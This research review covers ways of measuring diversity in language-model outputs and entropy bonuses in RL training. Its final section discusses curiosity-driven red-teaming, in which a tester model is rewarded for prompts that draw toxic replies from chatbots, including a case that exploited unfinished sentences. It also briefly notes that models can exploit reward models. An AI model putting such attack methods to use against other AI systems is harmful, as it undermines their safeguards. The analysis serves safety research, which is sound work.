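Average distance can favor duplicates even when the answers aren't opposites. Take two pairs of duplicates with a similarity of 0.2 between the pairs, and compare them with four answers that each have a similarity of 0.5 to the others. The average distance is 0.53 for the duplicates and 0.50 for the four different answers. The determinant ranks them correctly, with 8.8 for the duplicates and 11.8 for the different answers. When Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend cities, two cities made up 85 of 100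 answers in the version with average distance. With the determinant, the top two cities made up 67, and nine others shared the rest.

Another option is to look only at near neighbours. The *Chamfer distance* averages each answer's distance to the answer closest to it:

$$d_{\mathrm{Ch}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\min_{j\neq i}\big(1-e_i\cdot e_j\big)$$

A distant cluster doesn't mask near-duplicates in this score, but the score doesn't distinguish two ideas stated twice each from one idea stated four times, because every answer has a near-duplicate in both cases. In Zhang, Peng and Bollegala's experiment, sets with two sentences and a paraphrase of each scored 3.1 out of 100. Sets with three wordings of one sentence plus a different sentence also contained two ideas but scored 9.5, because the different sentence had no near-duplicate.

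Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, a method for automated red-teaming, point out that a new output's average distance from all earlier outputs becomes a less sensitive measure as the history grows. Suppose a prompt has a distance of 1 from each of 1,000 earlier prompts. If the model then repeats it word for word, the repeat's average distance is still 0.999, while its distance to the nearest earlier prompt is 0. They therefore average over only the few most similar earlier prompts.

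All of these scores depend on what the embedding model captures. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used Tevet and Berant's published sets of texts, which have human-based labels of high or low diversity. On one part of this data, a measure based on sentence embeddings had a correlation of 0.80 with the labels, and a simple cut-off sorted 90% of the sets correctly. This is good evidence that embeddings can separate clearly varied sets from clearly repetitive ones, but weaker evidence that they can rank two fairly varied sets, which researchers usually need to do when they compare training methods.

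The same benchmark also has a confound in another part of its data, where the low-diversity sets consist of paraphrases of unusually dramatic story endings. A measure based on the probability a language model assigns to each text could score these sets as varied because the endings themselves are improbable.

### Counting answers that differ in meaning

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. A story with the same plot but new character names is therefore not a new answer.

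To apply this definition automatically, the researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of model answers by hand. They used 1,000 pairs to train a classifier, starting from a small language model called DeBERTa, and kept 100 for testing. The classifier then sorts a model's answers into classes one at a time. It compares each new answer with a random member of every existing class. The answer joins the first class that matches, or starts a new class if none does. If $c_i$ is the class of answer $i$, the score is the number of different classes:

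$$\text{distinct}_k=\big|\{c_1,\dots,c_k\}\big|$$

*Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) divides this count by the number of answers and also reports average cosine similarity. Using both measures guards against the quirks of either one.

Because it relies on human labels, this count is more likely to measure substance than any count of words. On the held-out pairs, the classifier also separated equivalent from different answers better than BLEU or BERTScore, an older measure that compares embeddings of individual words. Still, the main text of *NoveltyBench* gives the classifier's accuracy as only 79%, and an appendix gives 71% on a validation set of the same size. Li and colleagues retrained a classifier on the same labels and got 78%. The 79% figure comes from only 100 test pairs, so its margin of error is about eight points.

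Errors of that size narrow the range of scores. Suppose the classifier gets each comparison wrong 20% of the time, independently. Ten answers that all mean the same thing would then score about 2.0 on average, because a single false "different" is enough to start a new class. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score about 5.5, because each new answer has many chances to match an old class by mistake. Real errors aren't independent, and the most varied model in *NoveltyBench* scored 6.74, so these are not hard limits. But they suggest that when a score falls from 5.28 to 2.08, the actual loss of variety could be larger than the drop in score.

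Long answers could bias the measure in the opposite direction, because the original classifier could process only 512 tokens and so classified them by their openings. Li and colleagues extended the limit to 8,192 tokens for training, but they list the original classifier in their evaluation settings. Answers that begin alike and diverge later might therefore count as repeats.

The count also doesn't reflect proportions. Ten answers split evenly between two shops and ten answers split nine to one both score 2, though a user would notice the difference. The entropy of the classes does differ, at 0.69 for the even split and 0.33 for the uneven one.

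For mathematics, Li and colleagues needed a new classifier because the original labels cover only open-ended requests. They collected solutions from eight models and had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label pairs as using the same strategy or different ones. Their classifier matched these labels on 89% of 200 held-out examples. This is higher than 79%, but it measures agreement with another language model, so it can't show that mathematicians would agree. The labelling instructions were also generous, counting two solutions as different even if both took the same general approach, provided that they differed in an important intermediate step.

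### Asking a language model

A researcher can also ask a language model to judge a whole set of answers and tell it what kind of difference to look for. The results depend heavily on how the researcher asks. When Zhang, Peng and Bollegala asked GPT-4o which of two sets was more diverse, it picked the second set 87% of the time, even though they randomized the order. They switched to having it score each set from 1 to 5, gave it examples that people had rated, and averaged five runs.

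They then compared the improved judge with five linguistically trained people on 70 pairs of sets. It agreed with the average person 80.6% of the time. Agreement among the five people had a kappa of only 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If they chose the first and second sets about equally often, two of them agreed on roughly 73% of pairs, and no judge could have averaged more than about 86% agreement with them. GPT-4o did well compared with that limit, and the larger problem may be that people don't agree on what diversity is.

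Zhang, Peng and Bollegala measured how often other diversity scores agreed with GPT-4o on which set of sentences was more diverse. On sets from GPT-4-turbo, Self-BLEU agreed 48% of the time, no better than chance, compared with 77% for average cosine distance and 81% for the best version of the Vendi Score. But much of the gap comes from nonsense and shuffled words. On sensible sentences alone, Self-BLEU reached 73.5% and average cosine distance 72.3%, though embedding-based scores still did better on sentences from two other models. People checked GPT-4o's judgments only on sensible sentences, so the results for nonsense rely on GPT-4o alone, which was instructed not to treat nonsense as diverse.

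Chen and colleagues used a much simpler prompt, which asked GPT-4o-mini to score two models' answers for diversity from 0 to 1 without defining the term. In its explanations, GPT-4o-mini praised the DQO-trained model for varied phrasing, "markdown-like formatting" and humorous tones, as well as for different content. A judge that gives credit for formatting can overrate superficial diversity, just as a word count can.

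To check this judge, the researchers ran a small human study with 18 prompts and four answers from each model per prompt. Participants scored from 0 to 1 how strongly they saw DQO's answers as more diverse than the baseline's. The average score was 0.66 from people and 0.67 from GPT-4o-mini. People favoured DQO on 17 prompts and were evenly divided on the other, which is reasonable evidence that readers can see the difference between the models.

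The study is much weaker evidence for the judge itself. The published scores from the judge and the participants have a correlation of only about 0.41, although Chen and colleagues call them highly correlated. With 18 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.74, which includes zero. The judge and the participants both favoured DQO on nearly every prompt, and a judge that always favoured DQO would have agreed with people about as often. Participants also rated diversity in general, so we can't tell whether they were responding to new ideas or new phrasing.

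In the one head-to-head test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o and o1-mini directly whether pairs of answers were equivalent, and both matched the human labels less often than a small classifier trained for the task. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

### Counting only good answers

Since nonsense can score well on every measure of difference, some researchers build quality into the score. *NoveltyBench* has a second measure, which imagines a user who reads one answer after another and asks for the next with probability $p=0.8$ each time:

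$$\text{utility}_k=\sum_{i\in N}w_i\,u_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{p^{\,i-1}}{1+p+\dots+p^{\,k-1}}$$

$N$ contains the positions of the answers that don't repeat an earlier one, so repeats add nothing to the score. A learned reward model scores each answer's quality, $u_i$, from 1 to 10. With ten answers, the first carries 22% of the weight and the last 3%. A model that gives one perfect answer ten times scores 2.2, while a model that gives ten different answers of quality 3 scores 3.0.

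Ranking models by utility gives a different order from ranking them by distinct answers. Among the 20 models that Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested, Llama-3.2-1B had the most distinct answers, at 6.74, but a utility of only 2.81. Gemma-2-9b had only 3.25 distinct answers but a utility of 3.93. Many of the smaller model's extra answers evidently scored poorly with the reward model. Li and colleagues mostly avoid utility because models can learn to exploit reward models, whereas the distinct count comes from human labels.

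A single combined score also doesn't show whether quality or diversity has changed. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) introduces GroupEval, which scores the two separately. A language-model judge sorts a group of texts into types, with no information about which system wrote them. The diversity score is the entropy of those types, weighted by whether the texts are valid, so gibberish should add little. This seems a better design than a plain count, but nobody has yet checked the judge's groupings against human ones.

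*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) uses a training reward that credits a story for diversity only if it first passes checks such as following the prompt and having a complete plot.

### Different in what respect?

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also object that an embedding distance combines genre, style and tone into one number. They have a language model label each story on these dimensions, and they score names separately. A name scores zero if it appears in every story and the maximum if it appears in only one. This conflicts with *NoveltyBench*, which counts two stories as equivalent if they differ only in their names.

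*Beyond One Output* (2026) interviewed people who work with sets of model outputs and found no shared idea of what variety in text means. One participant had asked for stories about a boy and his pet and got many different plots, all about "a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido", and wondered whether the shared characters made the stories similar. A writer looking for plots would probably say they didn't, but a teacher who needs thirty stories for thirty pupils might say they did.

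Programs can be compared by running them. Li and colleagues describe earlier work that treats two programs as equivalent if they give the same output on every test input. This measure is objective, but it counts two different ways of sorting a list as equivalent, so it would miss the kind of variety that matters when a model is learning to solve problems.

Even a valid diversity score needs a baseline for comparison. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) notes that ordinary diversity measures can rank models against each other but give no human baseline. *NoveltyBench* has a rough one from eight people at the researchers' own institution, who answered 100 of the prompts. When asked to name a winner of the Fields Medal, a mathematics prize, they gave seven different names. GPT-4o named Maryam Mirzakhani in four of five sampled answers to the same question.

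## When does an entropy bonus keep useful variety, and when does it produce noise?

An entropy bonus can give small gains when it is weak, when answers are short, or when it covers only tokens to which the model already gives a reasonable probability. A strong bonus over the whole vocabulary can ruin a model's answers, because the model can easily raise entropy by spreading a little probability over tens of thousands of tokens that make no sense.

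### The cost of a large vocabulary

Developers add the bonus to counter the fall in entropy that reward training causes. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)+\alpha\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{H}_t\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{H}_t$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution at step $t$, $T$ is the length of the answer and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

The entropy bonus comes from control problems such as robotics and video games, where it often works well. An agent in an Atari game picks from about ten actions. One random move rarely ends the game and may lead somewhere new. A language model picks from about 150,000 tokens, and only a few of them make sense at any point in a sentence.

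Suppose a model is sure of its next token, and the bonus then moves 1% of the probability evenly onto the whole vocabulary. Entropy rises by

$$\underbrace{0.056}_{\text{stray token or not}}+\underbrace{0.01\times\ln 150{,}000}_{\text{which stray token}}\approx 0.175$$

in nats, the unit of entropy when we use natural logarithms. Over 512 tokens that comes to 90 nats. Compare a model that writes no stray tokens but reaches ten points where two continuations are equally good, and splits its probability evenly at each. Its entropy rises by only $10\times0.69$, or about 7 nats. So the bonus for noise is 13 times the bonus for ten real choices, yet only $0.99^{512}$, or 0.6%, of the noisy model's answers contain no stray token.

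At $\alpha=0.01$, the stray tokens add about 0.90 to the objective and the ten good choices add 0.07, while a correct answer typically adds 1. With a 2% leak, the stray tokens add 1.72, which is more than a correct answer typically adds. The exact comparison depends on how the training code rescales advantages. The total bonus also grows with the length of the answer, while the reward for a correct answer stays the same.

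In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that entropy bonuses have worked poorly in language models because of this accumulation. If a share $\epsilon$ of the probability goes to bad tokens at each step, a chain of reasoning with $T$ steps stays intact with probability $(1-\epsilon)^T$. This assumes that one bad token ruins everything after it, which is probably too pessimistic, since a model can often recover from a misplaced word.

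*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* makes a similar argument with a theorem. Once training with a bonus has nearly settled, the shortfall from the best possible reward is at most an optimisation error plus

$$\alpha\,\big(\log N_{\text{all}}-\log N_{\text{best}}\big)$$

where $N_{\text{all}}$ is the number of possible answers and $N_{\text{best}}$ the number of optimal ones. In one of the paper's experiments $\alpha$ was 0.002 and answers could run to 3,072 tokens, which makes this term about 73. A bound that loose allows complete failure but doesn't predict it, and in that experiment the bonus slightly improved the average score. A toy test with 100,000 actions gives better support. The bonus helped when 10 or 15 of the actions were optimal, but not when 5 or fewer were.

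### Does the bonus really push probability onto nonsense?

*Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that an entropy bonus pushes hardest on the least likely tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, fewer than five tokens on average have a probability above one in a million. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability contains the factor $1+\log\pi(a)$, which has a large magnitude when the probability is tiny. At least 142,064 tokens have a probability below one in 10,000, and the factor for each has a magnitude of at least 8.2.

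Adding up these factors overstates the pressure, and Hu and colleagues themselves call the total a diagnostic, separate from the actual update. Training changes a token's score $z_a$, and the slope of entropy with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{H}}{\partial z_a}=-\pi(a)\big(\log\pi(a)+\mathcal{H}\big)$$

The leading factor $\pi(a)$ makes the slope for an unlikely token almost zero. Suppose two good continuations have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The slope for the second is +0.18. For a stray token with a probability of one in a billion, it is about 0.00000002, and the slopes for 150,000 such tokens add up to 0.003. So at first the bonus mostly keeps useful variety, as intended.

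The leak can still grow, and it grows faster as it gets larger, because the push on a stray token increases with its probability. A network also shares its parameters across tokens, so it can raise entropy everywhere by shrinking all its score gaps, just as a higher temperature would. If the right token leads each of 150,000 others by 20 points, the others together hold 0.03% of the probability. Dividing every score by 1.3 raises their combined share to 3%. This may be why, in one run from *On Entropy Control*, entropy looked stable under a constant bonus and then began to swing wildly after step 200.

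### What happened under strong bonuses

Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. With no entropy bonus and a limit of 512 tokens per answer, the trained model solved 64.12% of puzzles on a single try. With a bonus of $\alpha=0.01$, accuracy was 64.1 percentage points lower (reported as "64.1%"), which is about zero and below the 2.54% the model scored before training.

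When the researchers limited answers to 32 tokens, the same bonus lowered the score by 30 points. This smaller loss fits the leakage argument, since a 1% leak would leave 72% of 32-token answers free of stray tokens. But stray tokens at test time can't explain the collapse to zero, because the researchers tested the model by sampling only from the most likely tokens that together held 70% of the probability. That filter would remove a 1% leak entirely. Either training had flattened the distribution much further than a 1% leak, or the unfiltered training rollouts were so corrupted that the model almost never produced a correct answer to learn from.

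That coefficient is also ten times the one Huang and colleagues chose for their main comparison. With $\alpha=0.001$ and a 512-token limit, Countdown accuracy was 63.2%, less than a point below the run with no bonus. On MATH, a set of competition problems, weak bonuses helped when answers were limited to 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt at limits of 4,096 tokens or more. Even so, at 8,192 tokens a weak bonus lowered the score by only 0.4 points.

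Hu and colleagues saw a more extreme failure at a coefficient of 0.05, where the policy drifted to a uniform distribution. Every token in the vocabulary is then equally likely, so an answer is a random string of word fragments, symbols and characters from many scripts.

They also ran a more direct test of the leakage explanation on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. They scored it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems. Accuracy was 57.92% with no bonus, 53.23% with a bonus over the full vocabulary and 58.13% with a bonus over likely tokens only. Removing the tail removed the harm, which supports their explanation. But the restricted bonus brought essentially no gain either, and one problem on this test is worth 3.3 points. (The usual eight tries per problem give 240 answers, and neither 53.23% nor 58.13% is a whole number of answers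 out of 240, so the researchers probably scored those runs on a different number of tries.)

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a practitioner's experiments on a much smaller budget. After the search agent's entropy fell to 0.070 in its first version, Verma added a large entropy bonus in the second, and entropy exploded. Verma then reduced the bonus in the third version. The main text reports that entropy collapsed again, but an appendix table lists a "slower explosion" after a temporary peak in accuracy. Because these are opposite failures, the paper is better evidence that a large bonus can cause an explosion than that a small one permits collapse.

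Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the pressure toward collapse changes during training. That explanation is plausible, but two settings on one agent are weak evidence for a claim about every setting. Huang and colleagues used a constant bonus of 0.001 on two models and saw only small changes in accuracy.

These explosions produced different kinds of output. Verma describes the second version's text as "incoherent noise". In *On Entropy Control*, a run with a constant coefficient produced longer answers, with repeated patterns of reasoning that did not improve the score. A high-entropy answer can be repetitive because a model can repeat a step many times in slightly different words while its choice of each word is uncertain.

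### Where the ordinary bonus helped

*On Entropy Control* also gives a reason to use an entropy bonus. It proves that, for a simplified policy with a separate score for each token in each context, the slope of the expected reward is at most twice the policy's entropy. Learning therefore stops when entropy reaches zero, even if the model has not found good answers.

The paper compares plain GRPO with GRPO plus an ordinary entropy bonus on two small reasoning models. Averaged over six maths tests, the bonus raised accuracy from 45.0% to 45.2% for one model and from 61.6% to 62.5% for the other. Training with the bonus also reached plain GRPO's best score sooner, in 49 GPU-hours instead of 57 for the first model and 215 instead of 237 for the second. The accuracy gains are so small that they may be luck, especially since the paper reports each method's best checkpoint, chosen by test score.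 The faster training is more interesting, and is what we would expect if the bonus mainly delays the point at which learning slows.

In the main comparison by Huang and colleagues, an ordinary entropy bonus helped slightly in two of six cases and hurt slightly in four. Both gains, of 0.1 and 0.2 points, came from the larger model.

### Limiting the bonus to plausible tokens

If the tail causes the harm, one fix is to exclude it from the entropy bonus. Huang and colleagues do this with *trust region entropy*. At each step, they take a set of plausible tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and reward the entropy of the resulting distribution. The set contains either the two most likely tokens or the smallest group that holds 99% of the probability.

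The 99% rule has an advantage at steps with only one sensible continuation. After "2 + 2 =", a bonus on the top two tokens rewards uncertainty between "4" and a wrong answer. Under the 99% rule, a model that gives "4" a probability of 0.995 gets no bonus at that step. On Countdown, training with the top-two bonus was unstable, and the average probability of the model's first choice dropped to about 0.67 midway through training. Training with the 99% rule recovered quickly from a smaller disturbance, and that probability settled at about 0.9. With no bonus, it was about 0.99.

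*On Entropy Control* uses a method called AEnt, which computes entropy over only the more likely tokens (a *clamped* bonus) and adjusts the bonus's coefficient during training. In one experiment, the coefficient rose whenever entropy fell below 0.15 and dropped whenever entropy went above 0.24.

This table compares the restricted bonuses with an ordinary bonus and with none. Scores are percentages of problems solved on a single try.

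| Test and model | No bonus | Whole vocabulary | Plausible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5B (Huang and colleagues) | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| Countdown, 7B (Huang and colleagues) | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| MATH, 1.5B (Huang and colleagues) | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| MATH, 7B (Huang and colleagues) | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| Six maths tests, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (*On Entropy Control*) | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
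| Six maths tests, DeepSeek-R1 distilled 1.5B (*On Entropy Control*) | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B (Hu and colleagues) | 57.9 | 53.2 | 58.1 |

The restricted bonus has the highest score in every row, a modest improvement of 0.2 to 2.9 points over no bonus.

It is less clear that removing the tail explains AEnt's gains. In its first experiment, AEnt left out the least likely third of tokens. If that means a third of the vocabulary by count, as the definition suggests, about 100,000 tokens still counted toward the bonus, and the highest possible entropy fell only from 11.9 nats to 11.5. By contrast, Huang and colleagues found that widening the set from just two tokens to ten lowered Countdown accuracy from 66.3% to 65.0%. The adaptive coefficient doesn't seem to explain the accuracy gains either. In a separate comparison, a constant coefficient gave similar scores,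 and the adaptive one mainly kept answers shorter.

Huang and colleagues also tested a bonus that only discouraged confidence in the top token. Countdown accuracy fell to 60.8%, compared with 64.1% with no bonus. This suggests that the effect of a bonus depends on which tokens gain the probability that the top token loses.

They also trained models on chat prompts with a learned reward model, where the 99% rule raised the smaller model's average reward from 3.24 to 3.88. I put less weight on this result because the reward model's scores ran from about −3.5 to 4.0 and the researchers left reward hacking out of their analysis.

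The numbers in the table show that a restricted bonus can make a model more accurate, perhaps because the model explores more during training. They don't show that the trained model solves problems in more ways, because none of them measures variety.

### Changing the update instead of adding a bonus

Other methods keep the same objective but change which tokens the update can affect. GRPO and PPO compare a token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it. In a successful answer, once the ratio passes a limit, typically 1.2, that token no longer contributes to the update. A token that started at 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one that started above 83% can never reach it, because its probability would have to exceed 100%. The rule therefore restricts the growth of rare successful choices but not common ones.

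*Clip-Higher*, part of the popular GRPO variant DAPO, raises the upper limit, for example to 1.28. In *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that most tokens that hit the limits in the first ten steps of a GRPO run had low probability. Raising the upper limit slowed the fall in entropy and sometimes reversed it. Loosening the lower limit made entropy fall faster, because training could then make rare, unsuccessful choices even less likely.

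In Verma's fourth version, Clip-Higher delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Hu and colleagues retrained four models with DAPO and got average scores 0.8 to 1.8 points above plain GRPO on three and 2.5 points below it on the fourth. DAPO combines Clip-Higher with other changes, so these differences don't isolate the effect of the higher clipping limit.

*Clip-Cov* is based on Cui and colleagues' covariance explanation for the loss of entropy. It finds tokens with an unusually high covariance between probability and advantage, and leaves a small number of them out of the update. Verma used it in the fifth version of the search agent, with no entropy bonus, and excluded about two tokens in 10,000. Entropy swung up and down by shrinking amounts, then drifted down slowly from about 0.73 to 0.64.

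This was the only one of Verma's five versions in which entropy neither collapsed nor exploded. Its effect on accuracy is harder to judge, because the best checkpoint scored 66.7% on a trivia test with about 36 questions but 55.6% and 44.0% in two evaluations with 500 questions. Verma also applied Clip-Cov, along with a KL penalty, to a programming agent whose training had previously collapsed within 30 steps, and the training no longer collapsed. A later version of that agent stayed stable for 146 steps but did not learn to solve the tasks.

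Results elsewhere are mixed. Huang and colleagues tested KL-Cov, a close relative that puts a KL penalty on the high-covariance tokens, and it beat plain PPO in all six comparisons. When Hu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, both covariance methods averaged 39.3%, while plain GRPO averaged 41.2%.

The explanation behind Clip-Cov may also be wrong in detail. Hao and colleagues compared Cui and colleagues' covariance estimate with the actual changes in entropy during training. The rank correlation was between 0.04 and 0.08 across three models, so the estimate barely predicted which changes would be large. Hao and colleagues' formula, which also accounts for clipping and the entropy at each position, had a correlation of 0.61 to 0.72. Clip-Cov could still work, partly because in Jin and colleagues' runs, leaving out even random tokens in successful answers preserved some entropy.

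### Random words and different methods

Even a bonus that produces no nonsense can reward the wrong kind of variety. Suppose every answer $y$ uses exactly one method $M$. The entropy of whole answers then splits into two parts:

$$\mathcal{H}(y)=\mathcal{H}(M)+\mathcal{H}(y\mid M)$$

The first part is uncertainty about which method to use, and the second is uncertainty about how to word it. An entropy bonus rewards both equally per nat. If a problem has four methods, the first part can't exceed $\ln 4$, or 1.4 nats. Twenty places where the model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms add 13.9 nats to the second. A model that always uses one method but varies those twenty words would therefore earn ten times the bonus of a model that uses all four methods equally often with fixed wording. This may help explain why entropy bonuses have had little effect in red-teaming.

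Some tokens determine which method a solution uses. A solution that begins "Let $x$ be" will probably continue with algebra, and one that begins "Draw" with a diagram. Researchers call such points *forks* and often look for them where entropy is high. Verma compared a 14-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on 2,048 tokens of mathematics. The 10% of tokens with the highest entropy accounted for 70% of the total change in log-probability, and the rank correlation between a token's entropy and its change was 0.95.

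Verma concludes from this that reinforcement learning changes almost nothing except forks. But arithmetic explains part of the pattern. If training raises a token's score by 0.1 relative to the alternatives, its log-probability rises by about 0.05 when its probability is 0.5, but by only 0.0001 when its probability is 0.999. Even random changes to the scores would therefore show up mostly at uncertain tokens. Many uncertain tokens are also only choices of wording.

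Attempts to focus training on uncertain tokens have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues tested a method that trains only on the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. It beat plain PPO by small margins in four of six comparisons and did worse in the other two. Hao and colleagues studied methods that give uncertain tokens a larger advantage. These tokens cause the largest changes in entropy in either direction, so the extra weight sped up the collapse once entropy had started to fall.

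*Semantic entropy* tries to measure the part that matters. It groups answers by meaning and computes entropy over the groups:

$$\mathcal{H}_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{k}P(C_k)\log P(C_k)$$

Here $P(C_k)$ is the total probability of the answers in group $C_k$. Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, use semantic entropy in a method called SENT. For mathematics, they group solutions by final answer. If solutions with the answer 12 have three-quarters of the probability and solutions with the answer 15 have a quarter, semantic entropy is 0.56, however much the wording varies.

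This definition ignores differences in method as well as wording. An algebraic solution and a geometric one that both reach "12" belong to the same group, so a model that always gets the right answer has a semantic entropy of zero even if its solutions use five different methods. A bonus for semantic entropy would reward the model for giving different answers, and on a problem with one right answer, that means rewarding mistakes.

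SENT avoids that problem by using semantic entropy to order the training data rather than as a reward. Cao and colleagues measure it once, before training, and order the problems from those on which the model's answers agree to those on which they differ. Starting with easy problems is meant to avoid the aggressive early updates that reduce entropy. (A problem that the model always gets wrong in the same way would also count as easy.) During training, a KL penalty limits changes to low-entropy tokens and is stronger for those with high covariance. In their comparison, entropy collapsed under plain GRPO and exploded under GRPO with an entropy bonus, while SENT avoided both. They report better results than other entropy-based methods on six tests, with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

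Hu and colleagues try to get variety between whole solutions while allowing the model to be confident within each one. Their method, Info-GRPO, adds a line such as "Choosing random seed 7" to the prompt for half of the rollouts. It then adds this term to the objective:

$$0.005\,\big(0.5\,\mathcal{H}_{\text{no seed}}-\mathcal{H}_{\text{seed}}\big)$$

Ideally, each seed leads the model to a different approach, which it then follows confidently. Average accuracy on five maths tests was 2.9 to 4.0 points higher than with GRPO for three models and 0.2 points higher for a fourth.

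However, the formula doesn't compare answers from different seeds, so it doesn't prevent every seed from leading to the same solution. If the model ignored the seed, the two entropies would be equal and the term would become a penalty on entropy. Hu and colleagues found that embeddings of answers from different seeds lay further apart than those from the same seed, which suggests that the seeds had some effect. They also found that using seeds without the added term lowered one model's average from 45.0% to 42.2%. But they did not test the term with one fixed seed, and they acknowledge that this leaves open how much the seeds contribute. Entropy fell faster under Info-GRPO than under plain GRPO, so some of the gain may come from making the model more certain.

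## Does curiosity-driven red-teaming find new failures or new wordings?

Curiosity-driven red-teaming produces far more distinct prompts than ordinary reward training does. But the best-known experiment did not measure how many distinct faults those prompts expose, and many of its published examples were errors by the classifier that scored them. A stronger test is to train a model on the prompts found this way and then try attacks it has not seen. The few researchers who have done this got mixed results from rewarding novel wording and better results from rewarding novel strategies.

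### The tester that kept asking about invisibility

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model, the tester, write questions for a chatbot while a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive. Without training for this task, the tester wrote 500,000 different questions, and 3.7% of them drew offensive replies. They then trained the tester by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on the classifier's score and a KL penalty to keep it from repeating a single question. With the weakest penalty they tried, over 40% of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

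A stronger KL penalty preserved more variety in the questions but led to fewer offensive replies. At the strongest setting, the questions were about as varied and as effective as those of paid human testers. The penalty did not reward the testing model for trying something new.

### Paying for prompts that are not in memory

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added such a reward. Their tester $\pi$ reads some sample text $z$ and writes a test prompt $x$, and the target model gives a reply $y$. Training maximises the average of

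$$R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x\mid z)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid z)}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x\mid z)+\lambda_S B_{\text{Self-BLEU}}(x)+\lambda_C B_{\cos}(x)$$

- $R(y)$ is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is toxic. No other term depends on the target.
- The second term is the KL penalty, which keeps prompts close to ordinary language.
- The third is an entropy bonus.
- $B_{\text{Self-BLEU}}$ is minus the overlap in word sequences between the new prompt and all the prompts the tester has written during training.
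- $B_{\cos}$ is minus the similarity between the new prompt's embedding and those of the earlier prompts.

The last two terms differ from the entropy bonus because they depend on the past. Suppose a tester has ten questions that work and asks each equally often. The entropy of its choice is always $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats, so the entropy bonus is the same for the hundred-thousandth question as for the first. A novelty reward drops once the tester has asked all ten, because every further copy matches something in memory. A tester that worked through a long list in a fixed order would have zero entropy, even though every question would be new. The memory holds only wordings and embeddings, so it can't show whether two different questions expose the same fault.

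When the target was a chatbot, Hong and colleagues also had to add a penalty for gibberish. A separate detector estimated the probability that a prompt was keyboard noise, word salad or badly broken grammar, and they subtracted this from the reward. Their published weights suggest why the KL penalty wasn't enough. It combines with the entropy bonus into

$$-(\beta+\lambda_E)\Big[\log\pi(x\mid z)-\frac{\beta}{\beta+\lambda_E}\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid z)\Big]$$

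With $\beta=0.001$ and $\lambda_E=0.01$, the fraction is 1/11. The two terms together therefore pull the tester toward text sampled from the reference model with its log-probabilities divided by 11, which is roughly a temperature of 11 and gives close to random text. The pull is weak, and the researchers gave the same gibberish penalty to a tester trained without curiosity, so the entropy bonus may not be the only cause.

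### What the curious tester found

The tester was GPT-2, an old model with only 137 million parameters. Hong and colleagues compared the curiosity-driven tester with one trained by plain reinforcement learning and one rewarded for drawing varied *replies* from the target. Each tester wrote 100,000 prompts for a small model that continues film reviews and 40,000 for each of two chatbots. The curiosity-driven tester drew toxic replies about as often as the others or more often, and its successful prompts were more varied by Self-BLEU and embedding distance.

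Its reward included those same two measures, so its lead on them is weak evidence that it found new failures. A better sign is that it also drew more varied replies from one of the chatbots, Dolly, although it wasn't rewarded for doing so. Those replies were even more varied than the ones drawn by the tester that was rewarded for varied replies. Hong and colleagues suggest that that tester compared replies only within the current batch, so it could be rewarded again later for drawing the same ones. If so, this is another advantage of having a memory.

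Ablations on the film-review task also suggest that rewarding difference from earlier outputs works better than adding randomness. An entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity slightly and left Self-BLEU diversity unchanged, while a Self-BLEU reward alone raised both. Raising the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0 added some variety, but much less than the full set of curiosity rewards.

In a larger test, each tester wrote 120,000 prompts against Vicuna-7B and another 120,000 against a version of GPT-3.5. The curious tester produced about 50,000 different prompts whose replies scored above 0.9 for toxicity, while the others produced around 500. (Plain reinforcement learning varied widely, with 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 such prompts in four runs against GPT-3.5.) This count treats two prompts as different if a single character differs. It can be used to detect testers that repeat prompts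 word for word, but it doesn't measure how many different faults the prompts expose.

In the experiment with Dolly, for example, the curiosity-driven tester sometimes succeeded by leaving its sentences unfinished, because Dolly tended to continue them instead of treating them as instructions. This is a real weakness, but a thousand different unfinished sentences would all exploit it, and the novelty terms could reward every one of them.

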